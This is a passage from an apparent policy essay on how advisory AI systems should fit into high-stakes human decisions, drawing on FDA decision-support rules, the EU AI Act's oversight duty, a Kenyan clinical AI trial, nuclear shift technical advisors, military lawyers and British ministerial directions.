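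Software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth criterion no matter how much it discloses. The FDA reasons that a health professional "is unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" of the advice, and that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. A small change in purpose can therefore change the legal status of otherwise identical software. For example, a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease can avoid the device rules, but not if it estimates the risk over the next 24 hours. The FDA also treats software for chronic back pain differently from software for back pain after an accident, and it regulates software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke.

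A recommendation to shed load within 30 minutes would fail such a test. Medical software that fails can still be sold if its developer meets the rules for medical devices, which can include getting FDA clearance or approval first. The same principle could apply to other AI advisers, so that someone else checks the adviser beforehand if the person deciding won't have time to check its advice.

Two law firm commentaries criticize the rule. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA cites only one paper, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. That is little evidence for a rule that covers so much software. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) objects that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.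 The 24-hour example helps, but it doesn't settle the many cases between a decision due today and one due next month.

#### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The 2022 version, which Innolitics transcribed in *FDA guidance clinical decision support software*, was stricter about single answers. Software that gave one specific recommendation, or a score for a patient's risk of a disease, failed the third criterion. The FDA argued that people are more likely to accept a suggestion without considering other information when it is the only one given than when it is part of a list. Software for time-critical decisions failed both the third and fourth criteria.

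On 6 January 2026 the FDA moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion and dropped the argument about single answers. It also said it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other requirements. Such software could now, for example, suggest a particular antibiotic or estimate a patient's long-term risk of heart disease.

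The two law firms describe this change differently. Cooley concludes that software with a single recommendation can now fall outside the definition of a device. Covington notes that the FDA kept its interpretation of the law and only promised not to enforce it. The text supports Covington, because a specific output or directive still fails the third criterion. A developer who relies on the exception therefore depends on a policy the FDA could withdraw.

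The old rule might have forced developers to pad a list with treatments that no good doctor would choose. But the new one gives the software more influence over the decision, because if the software judges that only one option is appropriate, the doctor never sees the alternatives. GridOptions avoids this problem by showing grid operators several plans. Covington adds that the FDA has not explained how developers should decide that only one recommendation is appropriate.

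Time-critical software is still a device because it fails the fourth criterion, even though the FDA has removed references to urgent decisions from the third. The 6 January version of the guidance removed most of those references but left at least one, which a commentary in the National Law Review suggested might be an oversight. The FDA deleted the leftover wording when it reissued the guidance on 29 January.

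Neither version explains how a chatbot for doctors could meet the criteria. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to draft guidance on the subject over the coming year.

### The European duty of human oversight

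Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it, particularly with systems that recommend decisions for people to take. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face against a database, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

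A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This goes further than the FDA's test, which covers the software and its documentation but not the clinic's choice of staff. Authority matters because a junior operator who needs a manager's permission to reject a recommendation does not really make the decision.

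These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the electricity supply, so the AI system in the control room might fall under the earlier date.

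Article 14 lets the overseer reject an AI system's recommendation, but the overseer also needs time to judge it. When MISO gave its first order in May 2025, it had nine minutes left of its 30-minute allowance. An operator who first saw a recommendation at that point could legally disregard it but would have little chance to find out whether it was wrong, even if warned about automation bias.

### A trial of an AI adviser in Kenya

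The FDA's test and Article 14 both assume that people who can check advice will make good use of it. That assumption can be tested at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi that uses a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers, who train for three years and often work without a senior doctor to consult, provide much of the care there. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read what an officer types into a patient's record and responds with a green, yellow or red signal and, where needed, advice. Its role is advisory-only because the officer makes every decision and may ignore the advice.

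The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, 2026). They gave an AI decision support tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers, chosen at random, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Family doctors who did not know which officers had the tool then judged whether treatment had failed. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

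Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not establish that the tool made any difference.

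#### Why the two results point in different directions

Officers without the tool did slightly better in the raw percentages, but those with it did better in the adjusted figure. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal. A likely cause is that the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, for instance because their patients are sicker, the raw comparison partly measures which clinic patients went to.

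In a made-up example, a tool reduces the rate of treatment failure at each of two clinics, but the overall rate is higher with the tool than without it. At the first clinic, treatment fails for 4% of patients without the tool and 3% with it. At the second, it fails for 1% without the tool and 0.8% with it. Officers without the tool see 1,000 patients at the first clinic and 3,000 at the second, and treatment fails for 70 of them. Officers with the tool see 2,000 at each, and treatment fails for 76. The overall rate is 1.9% with the tool and 1.75% without it, only because officers with the tool saw more of their patients at the clinic where treatment fails more often.

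The adjusted figure is the better guide because it largely compares patients within the same clinic, but it is still uncertain. The estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which few tools could achieve. The trial also left out anyone who needed emergency treatment on arrival, so it offers no evidence about the urgent decisions that worry the FDA.

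#### What the officers did with the red alerts

The trial is more informative about judgement than about health. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool raised a red alert, its most serious warning, and rated about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The published counts break down these responses by the quality of the advice.

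| Panel's view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |

The officers had some ability to tell good advice from bad. They ignored 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the sound advice. But sound advice was so much more common that they ignored 206 good recommendations and only 17 bad ones. If an officer's own choice is right half the time, as in the earlier calculation, officers would have to reject unsafe advice at about 22 times the rate of sound advice to improve on the tool. They rejected it at less than twice the rate. That ratio is very rough because only 42 recommendations were unsafe, but it is far below 22.

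The panel considered only 28.4% of the officers' responses justified. It approved of 180 of the 195 responses that followed the advice fully, but only 86 of the 573 that followed part of it and 18 of the 232 that ignored it. Neglect of sound advice was therefore a much bigger problem in these clinics than automation bias, the failure that the FDA and Article 14 warn about.

The panel may have judged some of the officers' responses too harshly. The same doctors rated both the advice and the responses, so a doctor who found the advice convincing would naturally fault an officer who departed from it. The doctors were also reviewing the cases afterwards, while the officer had the patient in the room and might have known that the patient could not afford a test. Still, such reasons are unlikely to account for most of the 716 responses that the panel considered unjustified.

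The officers with the tool did write better records. In a review of 2,000 visits, their diagnoses, notes and treatment plans were more likely to get a high rating, with odds ratios of about 1.7. The officers may have thought more carefully, but the software also let them copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-4o's writing.

### Making better use of advice

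An earlier study at the same clinics gave more encouraging results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult between January and April 2025. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

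The two studies conflict less than they appear to, since both found better records and neither found a clear improvement in patients' health. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool reported that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for that study and helped analyse it. For the later trial, OpenAI gave Penda Health technical support and computing credits but had no part in the research.

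The studies also differed in how hard Penda pushed its staff to use the tool. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice. In the 2025 study, Penda spent the first month fixing problems with the software and then began coaching clinicians. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert still in place, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. After the fixes and the coaching, the share fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for the rest. Clinicians with the tool made about 4% fewer treatment errors in the first month, a difference too small to rule out chance, and 13% fewer afterwards.

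#### The design of the screen

Penda's staff tried several designs, and their experience shows how much the timing of advice matters. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tested a version that checked the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The final version checks each part of the record as soon as the clinician finishes it.

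This last arrangement helps clinicians judge independently, because they must write down their own diagnosis before they see the machine's comments on it. A grid operator could likewise note a preferred remedy before opening the AI system's recommendation, although there may not be time for this in an emergency.

Other changes were meant to prevent neglect, since clinicians may start to ignore alerts that appear too often. In early tests, the tool raised many red alerts about details missing from a patient's history. Clinicians would have had to change their note-taking too drastically to act on them all, so Penda made the threshold for these alerts more lenient. A red alert stayed on the screen until the clinician acknowledged it, but unlike an alert that blocks an order, it left the clinician free to carry on. Clinicians had also been waiting in case a warning was on its way, so Penda added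 a green tick for records without problems. Engineers reduced the average response time to under three seconds. Since Penda made these changes together and followed them with coaching, the study cannot show how much each one helped.

There is some evidence that the clinicians learned from the tool instead of just obeying it. The share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but not among the others. Those who saw the alerts seem to have been avoiding mistakes before the tool flagged them. They may instead have learned what to write to avoid triggering alerts, but independent doctors also found a drop in errors, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

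#### Measuring judgement instead of obedience

Penda's coaching relied on one number, the share of visits that ended with a red alert still in place. Managers told clinicians their own rates and how they ranked among colleagues. This clearly got clinicians to pay attention, but they could reach a perfect score by doing whatever the tool recommended, so the number measures neglect but not automation bias.

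In Korom and colleagues' study, the doctors who rated the records found a significant error in 46% of cases where the tool's final response to a diagnosis was red, compared with 21% where it was green. The alerts were informative, but the doctors found no significant error in more than half of the diagnoses marked red. The exact figure is uncertain because the doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error. Still, a clinician who changed every diagnosis the tool marked red would probably have changed many good ones.

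A fairer measure would record separately how often people reject sound advice and how often they reject unsound advice. Ordinary work seldom provides enough bad advice to measure the second rate; the Kenyan trial, for example, had only 42 unsafe cases. A utility could add faulty recommendations to simulator exercises, where a mistake cannot black out a real district. But operators are likely to be more suspicious in an exercise than at the end of a long shift, so the results would overstate how often they reject bad advice on the job.

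When the adviser is very accurate, the operator's rate of rejecting good recommendations becomes the harder one to measure. If a system is right 99% of the time and an operator catches 60% of its errors, the operator must reject fewer than about 0.6% of its good recommendations for most rejections to be correct. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the utility would need to see the operator handle about 500 good recommendations without rejecting any.

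## Advisers without command in reactors and armed forces

The Kenyan clinicians ignored much of the good advice that appeared on their screens. A human adviser in the same room is harder to ignore. American nuclear plants have had an engineer on every shift since 1980, when regulators introduced the role after a serious accident. The engineer advises the supervisor in emergencies but has no power to operate the reactor or give orders. Similarly, armed forces have legal advisers who can tell a commander that an attack would be unlawful but cannot call it off.

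### An engineer on every shift

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from one of its reactors. The operators wrongly thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded from its studies that crews had to get better at recognising and diagnosing unusual events. Retraining operators and improving control rooms would take years, so the NRC also required every plant to have a Shift Technical Advisor on duty by 1 January 1980. The advisor had to have a degree or its equivalent in science or engineering and special training in how the plant behaves in an accident.

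*Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (Doane, 2021), a paper for the NRC's commissioners, traces the history of the shift technical advisor. Under the original guidance, the role was almost purely advisory, and advisers were "to have no duties or responsibilities for manipulation of controls or command of operations". They reported to the shift supervisor, who could station them in the control room or the plant's technical support centre, or use them as a go-between.

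An adviser who operates no controls can watch the whole plant while the operators deal with one pump or valve. In an emergency, the adviser typically checks many instruments to see whether the plant is still performing its most important safety functions, such as cooling the core.

The NRC meant the post to be temporary. Plants could drop it once supervisors had better qualifications and control rooms had better displays, but the NRC never said how much better, and the post has lasted for more than forty years. A utility that keeps its AI system advisory "until it has proved itself" will also have trouble knowing when to end the arrangement unless it first decides what would count as proof.

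### Earning the crew's trust

An engineering degree did not guarantee that a crew would listen. A supervisor with years at the controls might have to take advice from an engineer who had never run a reactor. The degree was evidence of knowledge, but the crew might never have seen the engineer use that knowledge when something went wrong.

*Crew Teamwork, Operating Practices, and Diagnostic Skills* (1993), the US Department of Energy's guidance for its own nuclear facilities, found that separate advisers were most effective when they routinely worked with the same crew. Such advisers already know the state of the plant when an emergency begins, and their colleagues find them more credible. Many plants now also give the adviser everyday work. According to Doane, advisers independently review whether equipment is fit for service, whether the plant must report an event to the NRC, and how risky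 a situation is.

An AI adviser could earn a place in the control room in the same way. The grid AI could spend months commenting on planned repairs and forecasting the load on each line before the hot afternoon when it recommends cutting off a district. By then, the operators would have learned where they could rely on it.

However, a record of good demand forecasts on 300 ordinary days is very little evidence of how a system would diagnose a spreading failure, and operators who have come to trust its forecasts may trust its diagnosis more than they should. Crews also need to see it handle rare faults, which in practice means simulator exercises.

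### The night at Davis-Besse

On 9 June 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost all water supply to its two steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, and steam generators of this design can boil dry in as little as five minutes. The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) reconstructs the night from plant records and interviews.

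When the reactor shut down, the adviser was on a 24-hour shift, asleep in a room about half a mile from the plant. The plant's procedures required him to be able to reach the control room within ten minutes of a call, and the room was close enough for that. The shift supervisor and an administrative assistant both phoned him soon after the shutdown, and he ran to his car. He had taken the post in January, and this was his first emergency shutdown.

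| Time (a.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:35 | One of the two main water pumps fails, and the reactor shuts down automatically 30 seconds later |
| 1:36 | Two valves close unexpectedly, cutting off the steam that drives the other main pump |
| 1:41 | An operator presses the wrong two buttons and shuts off the emergency water; both emergency pumps then stop |
| 1:42 | The supervisor corrects the mistake, but the emergency water valves fail to reopen |
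| 1:44 | The control room has no options left, and staff run to the pumps and valves |
| 1:49 | Both steam generators now count as dry under the emergency procedure |
| 1:51 | Operators start a backup pump; the adviser arrives at about this time |
| 1:53 to 1:55 | The emergency pumps start delivering water, and the reactor begins to cool |
| 2:11 | With the plant stable, the adviser phones the NRC |

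None of the operators asked for his advice. He consulted the emergency plan for the supervisor and made the official phone calls. In the first call he reported that the plant had lost its water supply, but not that the steam generators had almost emptied or that they had received no water for nearly 12 minutes. He had missed the start of the event and did not fully understand what had happened.

#### Whether an adviser would have helped

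The investigators concluded that the adviser's help was neither available nor required. The crew saved the plant without him, but they missed something that an engineer with no other duties might have noticed.

Once both steam generators were dry, the procedure called for a last resort known as feed and bleed, in which operators pump cold water into the reactor's cooling system and let hot, radioactive water out into the containment building. By 1:49 the plant had met the conditions for this step, but nobody in the control room knew. One condition was a water level below 8 inches, on a gauge that ran from 0 to 250. Another depended on whether the pressure was falling, and the control room had no recorder to show that. A display system that plants had installed after Three Mile Island could have shown both trends, but both of its channels were out of order.

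At Davis-Besse, the assistant shift supervisor was reading the procedure aloud, but when he reached the section on loss of cooling, he left to find out why the emergency water system had failed. The investigators thought it impractical to plot the readings by hand during such an event. An adviser with no valves to open might have managed a rough plot, or at least kept reading the procedure, which somebody needed to finish.

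However, the supervisor already had plenty of advice. One operator twice suggested feed and bleed. The operations superintendent said by telephone to prepare for it unless an emergency pump was cooling a steam generator within a minute. The supervisor waited, believing that the pumps would soon be working again and knowing that feed and bleed would shut the plant for days of cleaning. Water began to flow less than three minutes after the second steam generator counted as dry. The supervisor was right about the pumps but had little margin, and the investigators warned that a longer delay could have had serious consequences. A newcomer on his first emergency shutdown would have been the third person to give the same advice, and probably the least persuasive.

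#### Being there from the start

A ten-minute allowance made little sense at a plant whose steam generators could boil dry in five minutes. The NRC later considered whether advisers at every plant should be in or near the control room instead of on call. A survey a year after the event found only three plants where they were not, so the NRC dealt with those plants individually and dropped the general issue. On-call advice had been part of the original plan, and in 1981 the NRC still described the adviser as "available on-call" to the control room, even though it wanted the expertise to be immediately available.

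An AI adviser, like the adviser at Davis-Besse, can come late to an emergency. If the grid operator opens the system only when the alarms start, it may have every measurement but no record that the operator has already asked a neighbouring control room for help, or that the crew has distrusted one of the meters since lunchtime. To avoid this, the system has to run throughout the shift and receive a record of what the crew has done and heard.

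An AI system could also take over some of the paperwork. The investigators pointed out that the supervisor had to direct the recovery while also carrying out the emergency plan, which included classifying the event and notifying others, and that one of these jobs was bound to suffer. A human adviser who took over the phone calls would have to stop watching the plant, but an AI system could keep watching while it drafted the notification. A person would check the draft before it went out.

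Keeping a record of the advice is harder. The plant's computer timed major equipment changes to within five milliseconds. The administrative assistant tried to write down what the operators said, but they spoke too fast for her to keep up. Interviews with the operators did not begin until three days later, so the investigators could time the equipment changes far more precisely than the advice.

### Making the adviser an operator

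In October 1985, four months after Davis-Besse, the NRC's commissioners offered plants two ways to provide engineering expertise. Plants could keep a separate adviser or give the adviser's duties to a suitably qualified senior reactor operator, who is licensed to direct the work at the controls. The commissioners preferred the combined post because crews accepted such a person more readily. According to NRC's *Issue 175*, a 1986 letter to plants encouraged them to merge the two roles.

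A senior operator already has standing with the crew that a separate engineer may lack. The objection to combining the two jobs was that operating would crowd out advising, since someone with both jobs will naturally attend to the controls in a crisis. The policy made this more likely, because the person with both jobs filled one of the senior operator posts that the plant already had to staff, which left the crew with one fewer person than if it had a separate adviser. The commissioners also preferred that the shift manager hold both jobs, even though the adviser was supposed to advise the shift manager.

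Whether to appoint a separate engineer as adviser or train the supervisor as an engineer depends on how often the crew acts on the adviser's warnings. Suppose, using invented figures, that a supervisor misjudges an emergency 10 times in 100, and that a separate engineer would notice 8 of those 10 mistakes. Training the supervisor as an engineer, with no separate adviser, would cut the mistakes from 10 to 5. With a separate engineer, 2 mistakes would remain if the crew always acted on the warnings, but 6 would remain if it acted on only half of them. The separate engineer is therefore the better choice only if the crew acts on more than 62.5% of the warnings. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which would raise that threshold.

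The commissioners may have been right to prefer merging the roles if crews were ignoring their advisers. But they could also have tried to get crews to listen by giving advisers operating experience and a permanent place on one crew. That way, a second person would still have checked the crew's decisions.

In 1989 the commissioners considered requiring every senior operator to have a degree, but decided only to encourage it. They reaffirmed that plants needed engineering expertise on shift, and praised the adviser for providing "an independent engineering and accident assessment capability". The NRC's staff defended the post again in 1993. Doane reports that in 2021 every operating power reactor in the United States still had an adviser on shift, and that many utilities used licensed senior operators for the job. It is hard to see how a shift manager who is also the adviser can independently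 assess their own decisions.

A utility will face a similar choice if the company that makes its control software offers an AI adviser as an extra feature. Operators would find such an adviser familiar and convenient, but it would probably use the same model of the grid as their other displays. In 2003, MISO's software treated a failed line as live, and an adviser built on that software would have made the same mistake. A separate system with its own measurements costs more and may irritate operators when it contradicts their screens, but it can help them notice when the screens are wrong.

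### A reactor without the adviser

NuScale Power, an American designer of small reactors, asked the NRC to let it do without the post. Two senior operators and one other operator would run up to 12 reactors from one control room. In 2021 the NRC's staff agreed, the first time they had approved such a plan.

Part of the case was that NuScale had automated much of the adviser's work. In most control rooms, the adviser works out the state of each safety function from separate instruments. NuScale's displays show the state of each function continuously, alert the crew when it changes, and direct them to the steps that would restore the function. The staff likened these directions to the advice a human adviser would give. The procedures also start from symptoms, so the crew can respond before they have diagnosed the cause.

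The staff also relied on tests in which crews of three handled demanding scenarios without an adviser. After watching recordings, the staff judged the crews' performance, workload and awareness of the plant acceptable. The second senior operator had time to advise the one in charge. NuScale's operators must also study the subjects that the NRC once prescribed for advisers, including how to limit damage to the core, though none needs a degree.

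A second senior operator only partly replaces the adviser's independence, because that operator has the same training as the first, looks at the same displays, and has a station to run. The crews were also tested on scenarios written in advance, whereas an engineer is most useful in an event that nobody foresaw.

The NRC staff answered that a NuScale crew would have time to call for help. Operators do not need to act in any of the accidents that the reactor's design must withstand. Automatic systems keep each reactor safe for at least 72 hours, even if some equipment fails. In more extreme accidents, only two human actions matter much, and both are simple. If something strange happens, the crew can telephone an engineer, who can drive to the plant and read the records with days to spare.

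The argument depends mostly on those 72 hours. Davis-Besse also had a display meant to show the state of the plant at a glance, but it was broken that night. The staff limited their finding to NuScale's design and said they would judge other proposals case by case. A grid operator with 30 minutes to correct an overload is much closer to Davis-Besse's situation than to NuScale's, and has a weaker case for relying on an expert by telephone.

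#### The rule for new reactors

The NRC has since written some of this flexibility into its general rules. *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (Nuclear News, March 2026) reported that the commission had completed Part 53, a new framework for licensing advanced reactors. The text in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, requires each plant's staffing plan to describe how engineering expertise will be available to the shift "during all plant conditions", to help with situations that procedures and training do not cover.

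Under the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), staff should check that a plan gives the expert's location, expected response time, access to plant information, and means of communication. Response time is how long an on-site expert takes to reach the operators, or how long an off-site expert takes to answer their request. Authority stays with the plant's licensed operators, who must also approve any emergency departure from the licence.

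After Davis-Besse these are sensible things to check, but an expert who answers the phone in one minute may need another twenty to understand the plant's condition. A more basic problem is that operators must first recognise when they "encounter a situation not covered by procedures or training", which is when the expert is meant to help. At Three Mile Island the crew thought they understood what was happening. To have a chance of catching that kind of mistake, an engineer has to watch the plant without waiting for a call.

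An oracle has the same weakness, since it only answers questions. Penda Health's clinics had this problem when clinicians had to click a button for advice, so the clinics switched to automatic checks. A utility could similarly have ordinary software ask the grid AI a fixed question every five minutes, such as whether losing any one line would overload another. The AI would still only answer questions, but the operator would no longer have to suspect trouble before getting an answer.

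### Lawyers beside commanders

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expanded the Geneva Conventions, requires states to ensure that legal advisers are available to military commanders "when necessary." The advisers counsel commanders "at the appropriate level" on how to apply the Conventions and the Protocol, and on what to teach the troops about them. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, but its armed forces provide legal advisers as a matter of policy.

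A lawyer can warn a commander that an air strike would probably kill too many civilians for the military advantage it offers, but the commander makes the decision and may still order the strike. The commander is responsible for the result, even if the lawyer approved the strike.

Article 82 does not define when legal advice is necessary or which level of command is appropriate, so a large headquarters may have a lawyer present at all hours while a platoon under fire has none. It also does not require anyone to write the advice down. A lawyer may review a planned strike on paper, but in a sudden engagement there may be time for only a few spoken words, and AI systems that propose targets quickly could leave even less time. Secrecy and legal privilege often keep any record from the public.

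Military lawyers do much of their work before the fighting starts. They help write the rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may use force, and review plans with the commander's staff. When an urgent decision comes, the commander may have known the lawyer for months, and the orders already contain some of the lawyer's advice. The engineer asleep half a mile from Davis-Besse had much less chance to shape what the crew did. Utilities could use an AI adviser as commanders use lawyers, by having it help engineers decide in the spring which districts to cut off first in the summer. The engineers would then have weeks to find faults in its suggestions.

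American law also bars Defense Department officials from interfering with a military lawyer's ability to give a commander independent legal advice. But military lawyers remain part of the armed forces, and political leaders have a say in who holds the top legal posts. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the most senior uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. He said the department wanted lawyers who give sound constitutional advice and do not act as roadblocks. Critics feared the remaining lawyers would hesitate to give commanders unwelcome advice.

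In September 2025 Hegseth also approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges, which raised the separate question of whether enough would remain to advise commanders. Neither step changed the formal arrangement in which lawyers advise and commanders decide. Outsiders rarely see the advice, so they can't easily judge whether it has changed.

An AI adviser has no career to protect, but its owner can retrain it, rewrite its instructions or replace it. Suppose the grid AI recommends cutting power to 40,000 households, the operator agrees, and the public is furious. The utility might quietly ask the supplier to make the system more reluctant to recommend such cuts. Colleagues notice when a lawyer loses a job, but the next operator would get milder advice and have no way of knowing why. A utility could guard against this by logging which version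 of the system gave each piece of advice, and by requiring someone outside the control room's management to approve any change to the system.

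## What happens when advice is rejected

A British minister who wants to spend public money despite an official's recorded objection normally has to sign an order to proceed, called a *written direction*, which the government then publishes. The minister still decides, but cannot later claim that nobody objected. By contrast, a commander who orders an air strike despite a lawyer's advice not to may leave no trace that anyone outside the armed forces can find.

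Some organisations also allow *escalation*, in which an adviser takes rejected or unanswered advice to a higher or independent authority by a fixed route. American company lawyers must sometimes take a warning to the board of directors, and a NASA engineer can take one to the head of the agency.

### How a written direction works

Every British government department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department uses its money. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the government's rulebook on spending, gives this official four standards to apply to a minister's plan:

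- **Regularity:** the department has the legal power, the budget and the Treasury's consent to spend the money.
- **Propriety:** the plan meets high standards of public conduct and respects Parliament's control of spending.
- **Value for money:** the plan is good value for the public finances as a whole, compared with the alternatives and with doing nothing.
- **Feasibility:** the department can carry out the plan accurately, on time and with the resources it has.

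If the plan falls short, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The accounting officer tells the minister about the conflict, and they look for a change that would bring the plan up to standard.
2. If they find none and the minister still wants to go ahead, the officer asks for a direction and names the standard that the plan fails. The officer would normally talk to the Treasury first, but the Treasury's consent does not replace the direction.
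3. The minister signs the direction or drops the plan. In a hurry the minister can give the order aloud and confirm it promptly in writing.
4. The officer carries out the order "without further ado" and promptly sends the papers to two committees of MPs, the Treasury and the head of the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament.
5. The department publishes both letters, unless the public interest requires secrecy. Even then the auditor and the committees get the papers, with an estimate of when publication will be possible.

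From then on the minister answers for the decision to spend. The official must still bring the policy back up to standard as soon as possible and, if circumstances change, ask whether the direction still holds. A direction cannot make irregular spending regular, and it gives no protection if a court finds the action unlawful.

An accounting officer has more power than an adviser, who has no further say after losing the argument. The officer must refuse to proceed until the minister signs a direction, which amounts to a veto that the minister can remove. This makes the objection very hard to ignore, because the minister doesn't get the money without replying to it. By contrast, FirstEnergy's operator in 2003 could dismiss AEP's phone call and carry on.

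A utility should not give its AI system a similar veto, because it could block an urgent power cut. The utility could instead have the operator record the system's objection and a reason for overruling it, during the emergency if there is time and straight afterwards if not.

The procedure also misses decisions not to act. It applies to ministers who want to act when their officials object, so a minister who turns down an official's proposal to spend signs nothing. In the control room, the dangerous rejection is often a decision not to act. If the AI system recommends cutting off 40,000 households and the operator decides to wait, there is no order to sign. A rule for rejected advice in a control room therefore has to cover decisions to do nothing.

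### Same-day orders in March 2020

The procedure had to work quickly during the pandemic. On 17 March 2020 the British government announced grants of £10,000 for around 730,000 small businesses, about £7.3 billion in total. Six days later Chisholm (2020), the business department's accounting officer, told the minister in *COVID-19 Small Business Grants Fund* that nobody could show in advance that the grants would be good value. Some of the money would go to firms that would have survived without it, and some to firms that would fail anyway. Chisholm also doubted whether councils could run a new scheme quickly and without errors during a pandemic.

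The same letter listed reasons why the minister might reasonably go ahead. The government had a role in supporting vulnerable businesses and keeping up confidence, but the rules did not let an accounting officer consider these in the assessment. In reply, the minister adopted those reasons and ordered the department to deliver the scheme "with immediate effect" (Sharma, 2020, in *Covid-19 Small Business Grants Fund*). Sharma apparently signed the reply the same day.

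A second exchange on 23 March concerned only timing. Many councils could pay some businesses before the end of the month if they had the cash. Pocklington (2020), in *COVID-19 Response*, as accounting officer of the department for local government, proposed paying councils two grants worth £3.4 billion a few days early. This would move the payments into the financial year that was ending and break the spending limit Parliament had set for it. Pocklington had considered loans and more targeted help, but recommended early payment as the least risky choice. However, the payment would be irregular, and there was no time to ask Parliament. Jenrick (2020), in *COVID-19 Response*, signed the direction that day.

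Other departments moved just as quickly. Sharma answered a request about business loans on 22 March, the same day it was made (*Introduction of Coronavirus Business Interruption Loan Scheme*, 2020). On 28 March, health department officials asked for a direction to spend even if doing so breached Parliament's financial controls (DHSC, 2020).

A written objection and a signed reply can evidently be completed within a day, even with billions of pounds at stake. The officials were quick because they wrote down what they did not know, named the standard at issue and left the decision to the minister, rather than trying to finish an analysis for which they had no evidence. An AI adviser could do the same in a few lines, stating which check it had been unable to make. A day is still far longer than the 30 minutes MISO's operators had.

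Publication took longer. BEIS put the letters about the £10,000 grants online on 28 April, five weeks after Chisholm wrote, as *Grant fund for small businesses* (2020). Pocklington had asked for the other exchange to stay confidential for a time, because the letter discussed councils that might run short of cash and publicity could have made their position worse. The Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee learned of the direction from a letter of 23 March, which it published on 18 June as *Letter from the MHCLG Acting Permanent Secretary to the Chair* (2020). When advice is sensitive, it is sensible to tell an independent body at once and the public after the danger has passed.

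#### Counting the directions

Ministers gave 19 directions in 2020, compared with an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade, according to *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit* (Durrant, 2021), a commentary for the British think tank Institute for Government. Fourteen of the 2020 directions concerned the pandemic. The rise had started earlier, as departments prepared for Brexit, with seven directions in 2018 and five in 2019, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021).

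Some later counts put the 2020 total at 20. The difference of one could be due to a direction that stayed confidential for months and missed an early tally, or to a borderline case. In 2020, for instance, Boris Johnson authorised a payment of £248,189 to the departing head of the civil service, but this was not strictly a direction because officials had advised that the payment was regular and good value.

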